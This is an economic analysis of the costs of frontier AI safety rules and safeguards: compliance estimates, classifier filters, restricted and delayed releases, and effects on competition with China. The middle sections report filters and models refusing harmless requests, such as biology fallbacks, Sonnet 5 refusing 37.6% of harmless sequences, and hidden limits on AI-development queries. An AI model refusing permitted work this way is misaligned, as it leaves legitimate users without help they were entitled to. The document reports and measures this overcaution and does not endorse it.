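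Even if the GDPR caused the whole decline, it would be a weak guide to the cost of frontier safeguards. It applies to every firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU, and most of the estimated harm comes from huge numbers of small developers deciding that an app isn't worth building. It also restricts targeted advertising, which many apps depend on for revenue. A frontier developer has already spent a great deal on computing by the time SB 53's heavier duties apply to it, and is very unlikely to give up because it must publish a safety framework. Another study of the GDPR, which Perault and Ramaswamy cite, found that profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones, with large technology companies relatively unaffected.

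### Evidence from frontier developers

A frontier developer could measure its own friction fairly easily. It could record when each model was technically ready, when it was released, and what caused any delay. It could also count the projects that staff dropped for legal reasons and the job candidates who turned it down because of compliance work. Comparing these figures before and after January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, would show roughly how much friction the law added. Developers below the law's revenue threshold could be a comparison group, but there are so few companies that one late model could distort the result.

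No developer appears to have published anything like this. Anthropic (2026) comes closest, saying that it implemented the safeguards it activated in May 2025, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but that this might not remain true at higher levels of capability. Anthropic is in a good position to know, but it gave no figure and was defending its own policy. Developers also kept releasing stronger models through 2026 with SB 53 in force, so any friction was not crippling, but a slowdown of a few percent could easily have gone unnoticed.

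GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another hidden drawback, which Anthropic gave as a reason for revising its policy. Under the old version, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold would have triggered very expensive measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The safeguard could therefore have made the company's account of the risk less reliable. In a stall, this would matter less for the highest thresholds, because no model would come near them. But if the last model were close to a lower threshold, staff could spend years arguing about whether it had crossed it.

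## What compliance costs a frontier developer

No frontier developer appears to have published what it spends on complying with safety laws. The available estimates come mostly from think tanks, government agencies and trade groups. They range from 333 hours of staff time a year to $600 billion over a decade, mainly because they measure different things. Only three of the well-known estimates concern the developers of the largest models: Scott Alexander's guess of 1% of training costs, a 2023 calculation for the EU and a 2024 estimate by the US Commerce Department. The last two suggest that the direct cost is tiny for companies of this size.

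### The Future Society's calculation

The more detailed of the two is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The think tank published it while negotiators were settling the AI Act. The group was arguing for stricter rules on general-purpose models, so it had a motive to find a low cost. It tried to offset this by choosing assumptions that raised the estimate. It used San Francisco salaries, which it puts at two to three times European ones, and priced the European Parliament's draft Article 28b, which it considered the heaviest set of duties then under negotiation.

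The first cost is internal evaluation. The Future Society assumes a developer needs five extra people for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10²⁴ operations. Three are operations and legal staff, each paid €200,000 a year, and two are researchers, each paid €424,906, the highest salary it found in an Anthropic job posting. Three months of their pay comes to about €362,500. The Future Society also assumes the work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in computation, so a 10²⁶ model needs a little over five months and €644,000.

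Outside evaluators then check the model. They charge $3,000 a day for ten days a month, the developer assigns one and a half of its own staff to help them, and a flat €30,000 covers everything else. A 10²⁶ model gets a three-month evaluation, which costs about €83,000 for the evaluators, €103,000 for the developer's staff and the €30,000 fee, or €216,000 in all. The Future Society gives such a model a 90% chance of failing the first time and needing a second evaluation, so the expected cost is:

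1.9 × €216,000 ≈ €410,000

The last cost is €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system, meaning a company's written procedures for checking its own work. The Future Society based this figure on the European Commission's 2021 figures for much smaller products and used it for every model.

| Training computation | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Investment in the model | Compliance share |
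|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €362,500 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1.99 billion | 0.07% |

Compliance cost falls as a share of investment because a hundredfold increase in computation multiplies the investment by 33 but the compliance cost by only 1.7. Chips, other hardware and electricity cost about €19 million for every 10²⁴ operations, on top of a fixed €41 million for the development team's salaries. The work of testing a finished model grows much more slowly than this spending, and the paperwork hardly changes.

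This is an assumption by The Future Society. By its count, no private company had yet trained a 10²⁶ model, so nobody knew how long evaluating one would take. But the result doesn't depend much on this assumption. Even if internal evaluation grew in proportion to computation, it would cost €36 million for a 10²⁶ model, and total compliance would still cost less than 2% of the investment.

The calculation's omissions matter more. It includes nothing for protecting the model's weights, although the draft article required appropriate cybersecurity. It leaves out filters and other mitigations, on the grounds that companies already trained their models to avoid harmful output. It also leaves out lawsuits, fines and outside lawyers. It includes the staff time for 1.9 evaluations of three months each, nearly six months in total, but not the cost of releasing the model later.

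The final law also differs from the draft, in which Article 28b covered every foundation model, however small. The final Act presumes systemic risk only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the 1.34% share describes the cost for a model that would normally be exempt from the heavier duties. But the final Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, and the calculation leaves out the cost of doing so.

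### The calculation with 2026 budgets

Most of the €1.99 billion investment goes to buying the chips outright. The Future Society defends using this figure by saying that capital limits developers, but a company that buys a cluster can train several models on it. Dividing the compliance cost by the cost of one training run gives a higher share.

Suppose a training run costs $500 million, which fits the range in Dror Poleg's chart of the most expensive runs. Suppose also that every part of compliance takes ten times the staff and money that The Future Society assumed for a 10²⁶ model, so that internal evaluation alone occupies fifty people for more than five months. Compliance would then cost €14.1 million, or about $15 million at The Future Society's exchange rate, which is 3% of the cost of the run.

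A developer that released four such models a year would spend about $61 million on compliance. At its rate for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. Compliance would be about 0.15% of that, and less than 0.1% of Anthropic's total operating expenses. It would reach 1% of those expenses only if The Future Society's original figure were too low by a factor of more than a hundred. That seems unlikely for testing and paperwork, though it is easier to imagine if security and delays are included.

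### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) requiring quarterly reports from companies that planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquired a very large computing cluster. The bureau would have asked them about their training plans, security, ownership of model weights and red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Companies would have had 30 days to answer. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal, and the rule never took effect.

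The bureau estimated that the work would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies qualified. If 15 did, that would be 333 hours each, about two months of one person's time.

Trade groups objected. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), told the bureau that its figure "vastly underestimates" the work and asked for reports only once or twice a year. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, also thought quarterly reports too burdensome. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and concluded that the estimate was too low. It described 333 hours as the maximum per company, but that figure is the lowest possible average, because it divides a fixed total among the largest possible number of companies. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

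Neither CCIA nor the Chamber gave its own number, but the Chamber listed who would have to contribute: the people who run the computing, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand, and lawyers for each group. If forty people each spent one day on every quarterly report, the work would take 1,280 hours a year, nearly four times the official figure. The objection is therefore plausible, even without evidence of the true number.

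In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked three language models to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours compliance would take in the first year. The estimates were 1,140 hours from Claude, 380 from Grok and 280 from ChatGPT. Rinehart concludes from these estimates, and from similar ones for two California privacy rules, that official estimates are probably too low.

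This is weak evidence in the case of the Commerce rule. One model's estimate was below the official figure, another's was close to it, and the highest was four times the lowest. Nothing suggests that any of the estimates were based on records of how long such reports take. A language model can easily list plausible tasks and hours, just as a person with no experience of the work could. Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic".

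He has a better case that agencies are bad at estimating paperwork burdens, though they don't always err in the same direction. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed 200 official estimates and found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The disagreement over compliance costs hardly matters to a frontier developer. Rinehart cites a market rate of $395 an hour for some software engineers, which puts the official estimate of 333 hours at about $132,000 and Claude's estimate of 1,140 hours at about $450,000. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic incurs $450,000 in operating expenses in less than four minutes. The highest figure Rinehart reports, up to $815,500 a year, comes from the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency.

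### Where the 17% figure comes from

Discussions of the EU's AI Act often cite a much larger figure. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) says the Act could add up to 17% to the development costs of the AI projects it affects. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) applies the same figure to the total cost of an AI system. For The Future Society's 10²⁶ model, 17% would be about €339 million, 240 times the think tank's own estimate.

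The figure goes back to Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), who wrote *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* for the European Commission. They imagined an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. The proposed law had five requirements for such a system, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight and accuracy. Using a method from Germany's statistical office, they estimated how many minutes of work meeting each one would take.

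The work came to 343 hours a year, which cost €10,977 at €32 an hour. Adding €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for extra data brought the total to €29,277, or 17% of €170,000.

That is a serious burden for a small product, but the percentage does not apply to a large one, because a developer that spends a thousand times as much on a model does not need a thousand times as many supervisors to keep its records. The figure also covers "high-risk" systems, not frontier models. The law defines high-risk systems by their use, such as assessing students or deciding who gets into a school. The separate duties for general-purpose models came later.

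CEPS, the research institute that led the study, explains in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that even for high-risk systems, the 17% figure applies only to companies that were doing none of the required work already. After subtracting what companies would do anyway, Renda and colleagues expected the cost to fall to 11% by 2025. They also assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk.

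But some companies could pay more than 17%. Renda and colleagues left out outside lawyers, who charged €250 to €1,600 an hour, because they could not tell how many hours a company would need. They counted certification separately, at 10–14% of the development cost. A company without a quality management system might also have to spend €193,000–330,000 to set one up, which is more than it cost to develop the imagined product.

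The number became famous through the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also claimed that the law would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS thinks the center probably multiplied 17% by all European AI investment, the large majority of which the requirements did not cover. But the conclusion by Renda and colleagues made this mistake easy to make, because it describes the cost as roughly 17% of "total AI investment cost" without saying which systems they meant.

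Mueller answered that his figures included the cost of quality management systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Commission staff thought including that cost was misleading, because most companies that make AI systems already had a quality management system. The dispute about the baseline is reasonable, but it doesn't justify applying the cost to every AI system.

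Quoting "the EU's own estimate" adds to the confusion because there are two, one from the European Commission and one from a study the Commission relied on. The Commission's range for the total cost of the rules on high-risk systems starts at €100 million, while the study's range for the EU in 2025 starts at €347 million. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson (2021) point out that the Commission left out some of the study's costs and that the Center for Data Innovation missed this.

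### CCIA's $600 billion

The largest number in the American debate comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), which estimates what the federal government would gain by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes, and published the estimate while Congress was considering such a measure.

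CCIA counts 1,134 state AI bills of every kind introduced in 2025 and 131 that became law. The count uses data from July 2025, before California passed SB 53 and before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, so it does not include the main American frontier laws.

About $39 billion of the gain comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA starts with $1.3 trillion of federal spending on professional services over ten years. Using its own research, it estimates that AI makes workers who use it 15% more productive, and it assumes that uniform rules would increase the use of AI by a fifth. Contractors would then be 3% more productive, and CCIA assumes they would pass the whole saving on to the government.

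The other $561 billion, or 94% of the total, is extra tax revenue. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecasts that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. CCIA uses this forecast and counts 17.3% of the additional GDP as federal revenue.

However, Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, not of overriding state laws. CCIA attributes the whole gain to preemption, which implies that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if the states kept their laws. In its own calculation for contracts, CCIA attributes only a fifth of the productivity gain to preemption. Applying the same fifth to tax revenue would reduce the $561 billion to about $112 billion.

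Even that would be a guess about how quickly businesses adopt AI, with no estimate of what a frontier developer spends on a safety framework or an incident report.

### Fees, audits and automation

Few cost estimates exist for the newer state laws. Analysts for the California Legislature estimated that an earlier version of SB 53 would likely cost the state's Department of Justice "in the low millions of dollars annually". Taxpayers would bear that cost, not developers.

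New York will require large frontier developers to share the cost of the new office that oversees them, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The office belongs to the New York Department of Financial Services, which already gets all its funding from the firms it regulates. The size of the fee is still unclear. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million a year, more than The Future Society's total estimate for a 10²⁶ model.

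New York's other duties should add less cost because the legislature amended them to match California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that a developer can also meet the transparency requirement with a report it already publishes about a model. But the new office can make rules, so the cost could grow without a new law.

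The nearest comparison for the Illinois audit is The Future Society's figure of €410,000 for external evaluation. The comparison is rough because the Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework and doesn't have to test the model from scratch. The companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice also don't appear to have said how many staff work on it.

AI could make some of this work cheaper. Marino and Lane propose an automated system in which one program checks an AI system against the legal requirements and another repairs any faults, after which the first checks again. They argue that people will be unable to keep up with large systems that change constantly. But their paper is a design for future research and does not measure any savings.

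Their example is a training dataset with too many errors, which a program could plausibly find and correct. Judging whether a model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen is much harder to automate. Documentation is easier to automate, but doing so would save less money. If AI halved The Future Society's €360,000 figure for documentation and quality management, the total for a 10²⁶ model would fall by only 13%.

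### How a stall would change the bill

If the best models stopped improving, developers would have less to assess. Many costs arise only when a company trains or releases a new model. Companies would still release some new models to make existing abilities cheaper or to suit a new product, but a minor variant of a familiar model should take less time to test.

Other costs recur whether or not anything has changed. California requires a yearly review of the safety framework, Illinois will require a yearly audit, and New York will charge its fees. The company also needs people who can report an incident within 72 hours, even if none ever happens.

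Repeating work should be cheaper than doing it the first time. Rinehart describes an official study of California's privacy rules in which economists assumed that later risk assessments would cost 15–30% as much as the first year's. Estimates from the language models he consulted showed a smaller saving, though they may not be reliable. At 30%, The Future Society's €360,000 for documentation and quality management would fall to €108,000.

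The Commerce Department's proposed reporting requirements would have eased for some developers in a stall. A company with no large training run or new cluster to report would only have had to confirm this each quarter, and it could have stopped filing after seven such quarters. But a developer that kept training large models would have had to keep reporting, even if the models weren't improving. California's law requires summaries of internal risks every three months by default, so a developer with little new to report could presumably arrange a longer interval.

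Compliance costs would probably fall more slowly than the developer's other spending. Suppose again that a developer of Anthropic's size cuts its yearly expenses from $70 billion to $7 billion, and that it also goes from four new models a year to one. If compliance costs $15 million per model plus $15 million a year for recurring duties, the total would fall from $75 million to $30 million but rise from 0.11% of expenses to 0.43%.

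Profit margins would probably shrink as well. If the leading developer could no longer offer a better model, its rivals would catch up, and customers could choose the cheapest model. The developer in the example would earn $1 billion on sales of $8 billion, so its $30 million compliance bill would equal 3% of its profit. If competition reduced sales to $7.2 billion, profit would fall to $200 million and the same bill would equal 15% of it.

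Part of the saving would also be illusory. The Future Society left out the red-teaming that developers do voluntarily, which would become a compliance cost if they wanted to stop and the law still required it.

Developers could pass some of the cost on to customers, at least while their competitors faced the same duties. Companies below the revenue or compute thresholds would not face them, and in a stall more of these companies could offer a model nearly as good as the leader's. But avoiding compliance costs would give them only a small advantage. The developer with $7.2 billion in sales could recover the full $30 million by raising its prices about 0.4%, if it lost no customers.

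## What filters, restricted releases and delays cost

A filter uses computing power on every request, and a model that a developer holds back earns nothing. Such limits can cost far more than the legally required testing and paperwork. Companies choose most of these limits themselves, because American law sets no standard for how strict a filter must be or how long a developer must wait before a release. The main exception in 2026 was a government order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days.

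### The computing that filters use

Most of the public figures on filters come from Anthropic. Its filters are classifiers, small AI systems that check the main model's inputs and outputs. To train them, the company writes a "constitution", a set of rules for what to block and allow, and generates examples of both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, reported that the filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

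If Anthropic spent $20 billion of its roughly $40 billion a year in computing on running models for customers, a 23.7% overhead would add $4.7 billion. That is more than 70 times the $61 million that compliance might cost a developer releasing four models a year.

The filters have since become much cheaper. In January 2026 Anthropic's researchers described a design in which a very light classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a heavier classifier. This design needed about a fortieth of the computing of the version they compared it with. That suggests an overhead of roughly 1%, or $200 million a year in the same example. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a figure for the filters on its latest models.

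Customers would hardly notice a 1% overhead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a launch price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, the strongest model the company had made generally available, so the overhead would come to about 50 cents. Three months later, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with a model that cost an estimated 25% less for typical work, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

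### Harmless requests that filters block

Filters also refuse some harmless requests. The 2025 filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and the January 2026 design blocked 0.05% of that traffic. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said that the model's filters triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a session can contain many requests. If each request in a 20-request session has a 0.25% chance of triggering a filter, filters will interrupt about 5% of such sessions. Anthropic didn't say how many of the interrupted sessions were harmless.

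Most of the blocked requests were probably harmless, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a filter catches every dangerous request but also blocks 0.05% of harmless ones. In ten million requests, it would block 100 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless despite the filter's low error rate.

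The filters also affect some users more than others, which the average doesn't show. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5's filters caught almost all questions about biology at launch. The user then got an answer from an older, weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. This makes very little difference for a simple question but could matter a good deal for a long piece of research. Some users reported that their sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

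In August Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Ordinary health and education questions, such as how to interpret lab results or what a symptom might mean, should now get through. The first version had diverted such questions for two months, which shows how imprecise it was.

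Researchers in virology and toxicology still face restrictions, and their work is harder to separate from dangerous work. Constantin points out that making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic was so cautious because, in its own tests, the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

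Still, an experiment in *BioFirewall* (2026), which asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards, suggests that some false refusals are avoidable. Sonnet 5 refused to assess 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins, 76.4%, but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 refused essentially nothing. Sonnet's extra false refusals therefore came with little extra caution, if any. This was a laboratory test, though, so the percentages don't show how often working biologists get blocked.

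Evidence on security work is thinner. *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site, reported in July that Fable 5 was blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat, but complaints don't show how often this happens. Harmless requests are hard to tell from dangerous ones because a person who wants to repair a flaw and a person who wants to exploit it both have to find it first. To address this, Anthropic offers approved users Mythos, the same model with some filters lifted. Large organizations can presumably get approval more easily than a freelancer or a student can.

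Anthropic also limited requests for help with developing frontier AI models, at first without telling the users affected. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that after complaints, Anthropic apologized, made the limits visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. A hidden limit is worse than an open refusal because the user may spend hours trying to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

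Nobody seems to have estimated what this lost time is worth. If a million false refusals a week each waste five minutes of a user's time, and that time is worth $60 an hour, the loss is $260 million a year. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how users' losses could be as large as the developer's computing bill.

### What a month's delay costs

Suppose that a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue and that a new model would add 10% to it. If the developer releases the model a month late, it loses:

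$50 billion × 10% × 1/12 ≈ $417 million

That is nearly seven times the annual compliance cost of $61 million. A law that delayed every release by a month would therefore be expensive even if compliance took almost no staff time.

The developer would lose less profit than revenue, because it also avoids the cost of serving the extra customers. If serving them would have taken half of the new revenue, the month's delay costs about $208 million in profit. The loss could be smaller still if the company is short of chips, since it can keep earning money by running the old model on the chips the new one would have used. But some customers may switch to a rival during the month and never come back, in which case the loss continues after the release.

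The calculation also assumes that the safeguard caused the whole delay. A model waiting for a safety test may also be waiting for data center space, in which case finishing the test sooner wouldn't bring in any money.

### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos in April 2026 only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, a program to find and repair weaknesses in important software. It released Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters, to the public on 9 June. On the assumptions above, holding back such a model for two months would cost about $830 million in revenue.

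This figure is probably too high for Mythos, because Glasswing's members were already using the model and Anthropic needed time to build the filters that made a wider release possible. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gives no amounts.

To some extent, Anthropic had to choose between a longer wait and more false refusals. It said it had tuned Fable 5's filters cautiously so that it could release the model both safely and quickly. If it had spent another two months on tuning, biologists would have run into fewer fallbacks but waited two months longer for the new model.

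On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

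Both models returned on 1 July. Fable 5 had a new filter, which in over 99% of cases blocked the technique that had prompted the order, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In the example of the $50 billion developer, 19 days without the new model would cost $260 million in revenue.

There seems to be no estimate of what Anthropic or its customers lost. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy, so they had to bear any losses themselves. But few of them can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic's older models were still available. A withdrawal a year after the launch might have done much more damage. This one probably still did some lasting harm, because customers that have seen a model withdrawn without warning have reason to pay for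 a backup.

GPT-5.6 was a milder case. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had limited the model's first release at the government's request. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the lost sales from that restriction either.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing capabilities to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If each employee costs $1 million a year, the move diverts more than $100 million a year of work from improving products. Separately,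 the company paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the next model would add 10% to annual revenue of $50 billion, releasing it to customers six weeks late would cost about $575 million in sales.

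The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the effect on progress is much smaller. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group suspects this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so a run that starts in January can use whatever the company has learned since November. If the next product were also only two or three days late, the loss would be $27 million to $41 million. But the forecast doesn't cover product releases, so the true cost could be anywhere between that and $575 million.

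Some of the delay might have happened anyway. A reader of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training regardless. Outsiders can't easily check this. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. This is weak evidence that the delay didn't alarm investors, because it covers only one morning and the announcement included several other things.

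Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. This slows the use of AI models to help build better ones, but doesn't delay sales. He wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives two sets of estimates, both from the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland's figures assume that the wait applies throughout a period of very fast progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the model separately to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

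| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for a 60–90 day wait | 3.5–5 months for a 60–90 day wait | 126 days |

The effect stays fairly small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Whether the effect is a loss depends on how fast someone wants AI to develop. Lifland wants slower development and considers even the longer wait too short, while someone who expects AI to cure diseases would count the same months as a loss.

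Developers can also lose time by not being careful enough, as OpenAI did when it paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Two weeks without a model worth 10% of $50 billion a year would cost about $190 million. Preventing one such accident a year could save enough to pay for quite a few precautions.

### The same limits in a true stall

If the best models stopped improving, delaying a release would cost little, because the cost of a delay is proportional to how much the new model would add. A filter's cost depends on how much people use the model, whether or not it is new. The next table assumes $50 billion in revenue, as before, and a filter that adds 1% to the $20 billion spent on computing for customers.

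| Revenue the next model would add | Cost of a month's delay | Cost of the filter for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $417 million | $200 million |
| 1% | $42 million | $200 million |
| 0.1% | $4 million | $200 million |

Amodei's 14-day wait would cost nothing in a true stall, because the old model researchers used during those two weeks would be as good as the new one. A six-week pause in pretraining might even save money, because the company would postpone a large expense that brought little return.

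Some releases would still be valuable, such as a model with the same abilities at a much lower price. Delaying one would hurt customers and could lose the developer sales to rivals. But safety testers would have less reason to hold it up, because they would already know what a model of that kind can do.

If AI progress had stalled, a sudden withdrawal could do more harm than the one in June 2026 did. After several years with the same model, companies would have built far more of their work around it, and replacing it would take time. But they would have more replacements to choose from, since rival and open-weight models would have had years to catch up.

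False refusals should become rarer in a stall, because Anthropic could keep improving the filters for a single level of capability. In 2026 it launched a stronger model every few months and started with cautious filters, which it then had to loosen. Two months of work removed about 85% of the biology fallbacks, so several years should remove many of the remaining mistakes, although virologists would probably still have trouble.

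Users whose questions were sent to the second-best model as a fallback would also lose less as cheaper models caught up with the best one. But by then the second-best model might have the same dangerous abilities, and in that case the developer would have to put a filter on it too.

The cost of running the filter might fall as chips improved, or rise if more people used the model. Once an open-weight model had the same dangerous ability, attackers could use that model instead. The developer's customers would still pay for the filter and put up with its mistakes.

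## Whether the safeguards would cost the United States ground to China

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that rules on American developers help China. While models keep improving, this objection is serious because losing the lead could affect military power as well as profits. In a true stall, China would soon catch up whatever the rules were, and safeguards could only drive customers away from American companies.

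### The argument and the people who make it

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and he attributed America's lead to its "open regulatory environment" (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He also said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's pledge to make AI safe and trustworthy, but the United States and Britain did not (Adamson and Madhani, *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, 2025).

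Five months later the administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to keep their lead. But even this administration thought that some rules would help American AI. The plan tells the Commerce Department to test frontier models for national security risks, and it attributes the slow adoption of AI partly to complex regulation and partly to a lack of clear standards for managing risk.

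President Trump used the argument in May 2026, when he cancelled an order on voluntary model testing hours before he was to sign it. He said America was leading China and he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead". Two weeks later he signed a version that cut the testing period from 90 days to 30, as Sheehan (2026) recounts in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*.

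The think tank ITIF made the most detailed case that month. Its *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* reports that complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act took Meta 590,000 engineering hours, a year's work for 355 engineers. That is 118 times the 5,000 hours the Commerce Department expected all frontier developers combined to need for its reporting rule. But the Digital Markets Act is a competition law and doesn't address catastrophic risk. ITIF also objects to the GDPR and the EU's AI Act, and only the AI Act includes frontier safeguards.

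Some people who see AI development as a race with China don't oppose safeguards. Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead, but in its 2028 scenarios the outcome depends mainly on export controls and computing power. It also supports safety talks with China.

### How a stall would change the race

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so researchers often measure China's progress by comparing open models with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, while the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

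Other estimates use different measures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity, where the best open model was China's GLM-5.3. Dan Wang compares the two countries' leading labs directly in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*.

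| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, with closed models | 177 days |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, by length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Open and closed models, on cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Hoover Institution | Chinese and American labs | 6–9 months |

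While models keep improving, these gaps are short enough for delays to matter. Safeguards that delayed every American release by a month would use up about a third of the 93 days. But the true lead may be longer, because Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A company can also use a model in its own research while the release is delayed.

In a true stall, Chinese developers would be chasing a fixed target. The best score by a closed model rose by up to 45 points in the 177 days before 3 December. At that pace, a Chinese company would need about four months to close the 31-point gap between Kimi and Fable 5.2.

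China would probably take longer to catch up, because Chinese companies benefit from American progress. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower progress in America would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Companies can get close to the best existing model by copying it, but they can't easily surpass it that way.

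Even if China took four years to catch up, the American lead would disappear whether or not California required safety frameworks. Raschka's measure would then be misleading, because a Chinese model that reached 368 five years after Fable 5.2 would count as five years behind even though it was just as capable by the index.

The cause of the stall could affect how soon China caught up. If progress ended because the next improvement needed more computing power than anyone could afford, China might reach its limit first and stall with weaker models. The American lead could then last until training became cheaper. American safeguards would do little to shorten that lead, because it would depend on how much computing power each country had rather than on how fast companies released models.

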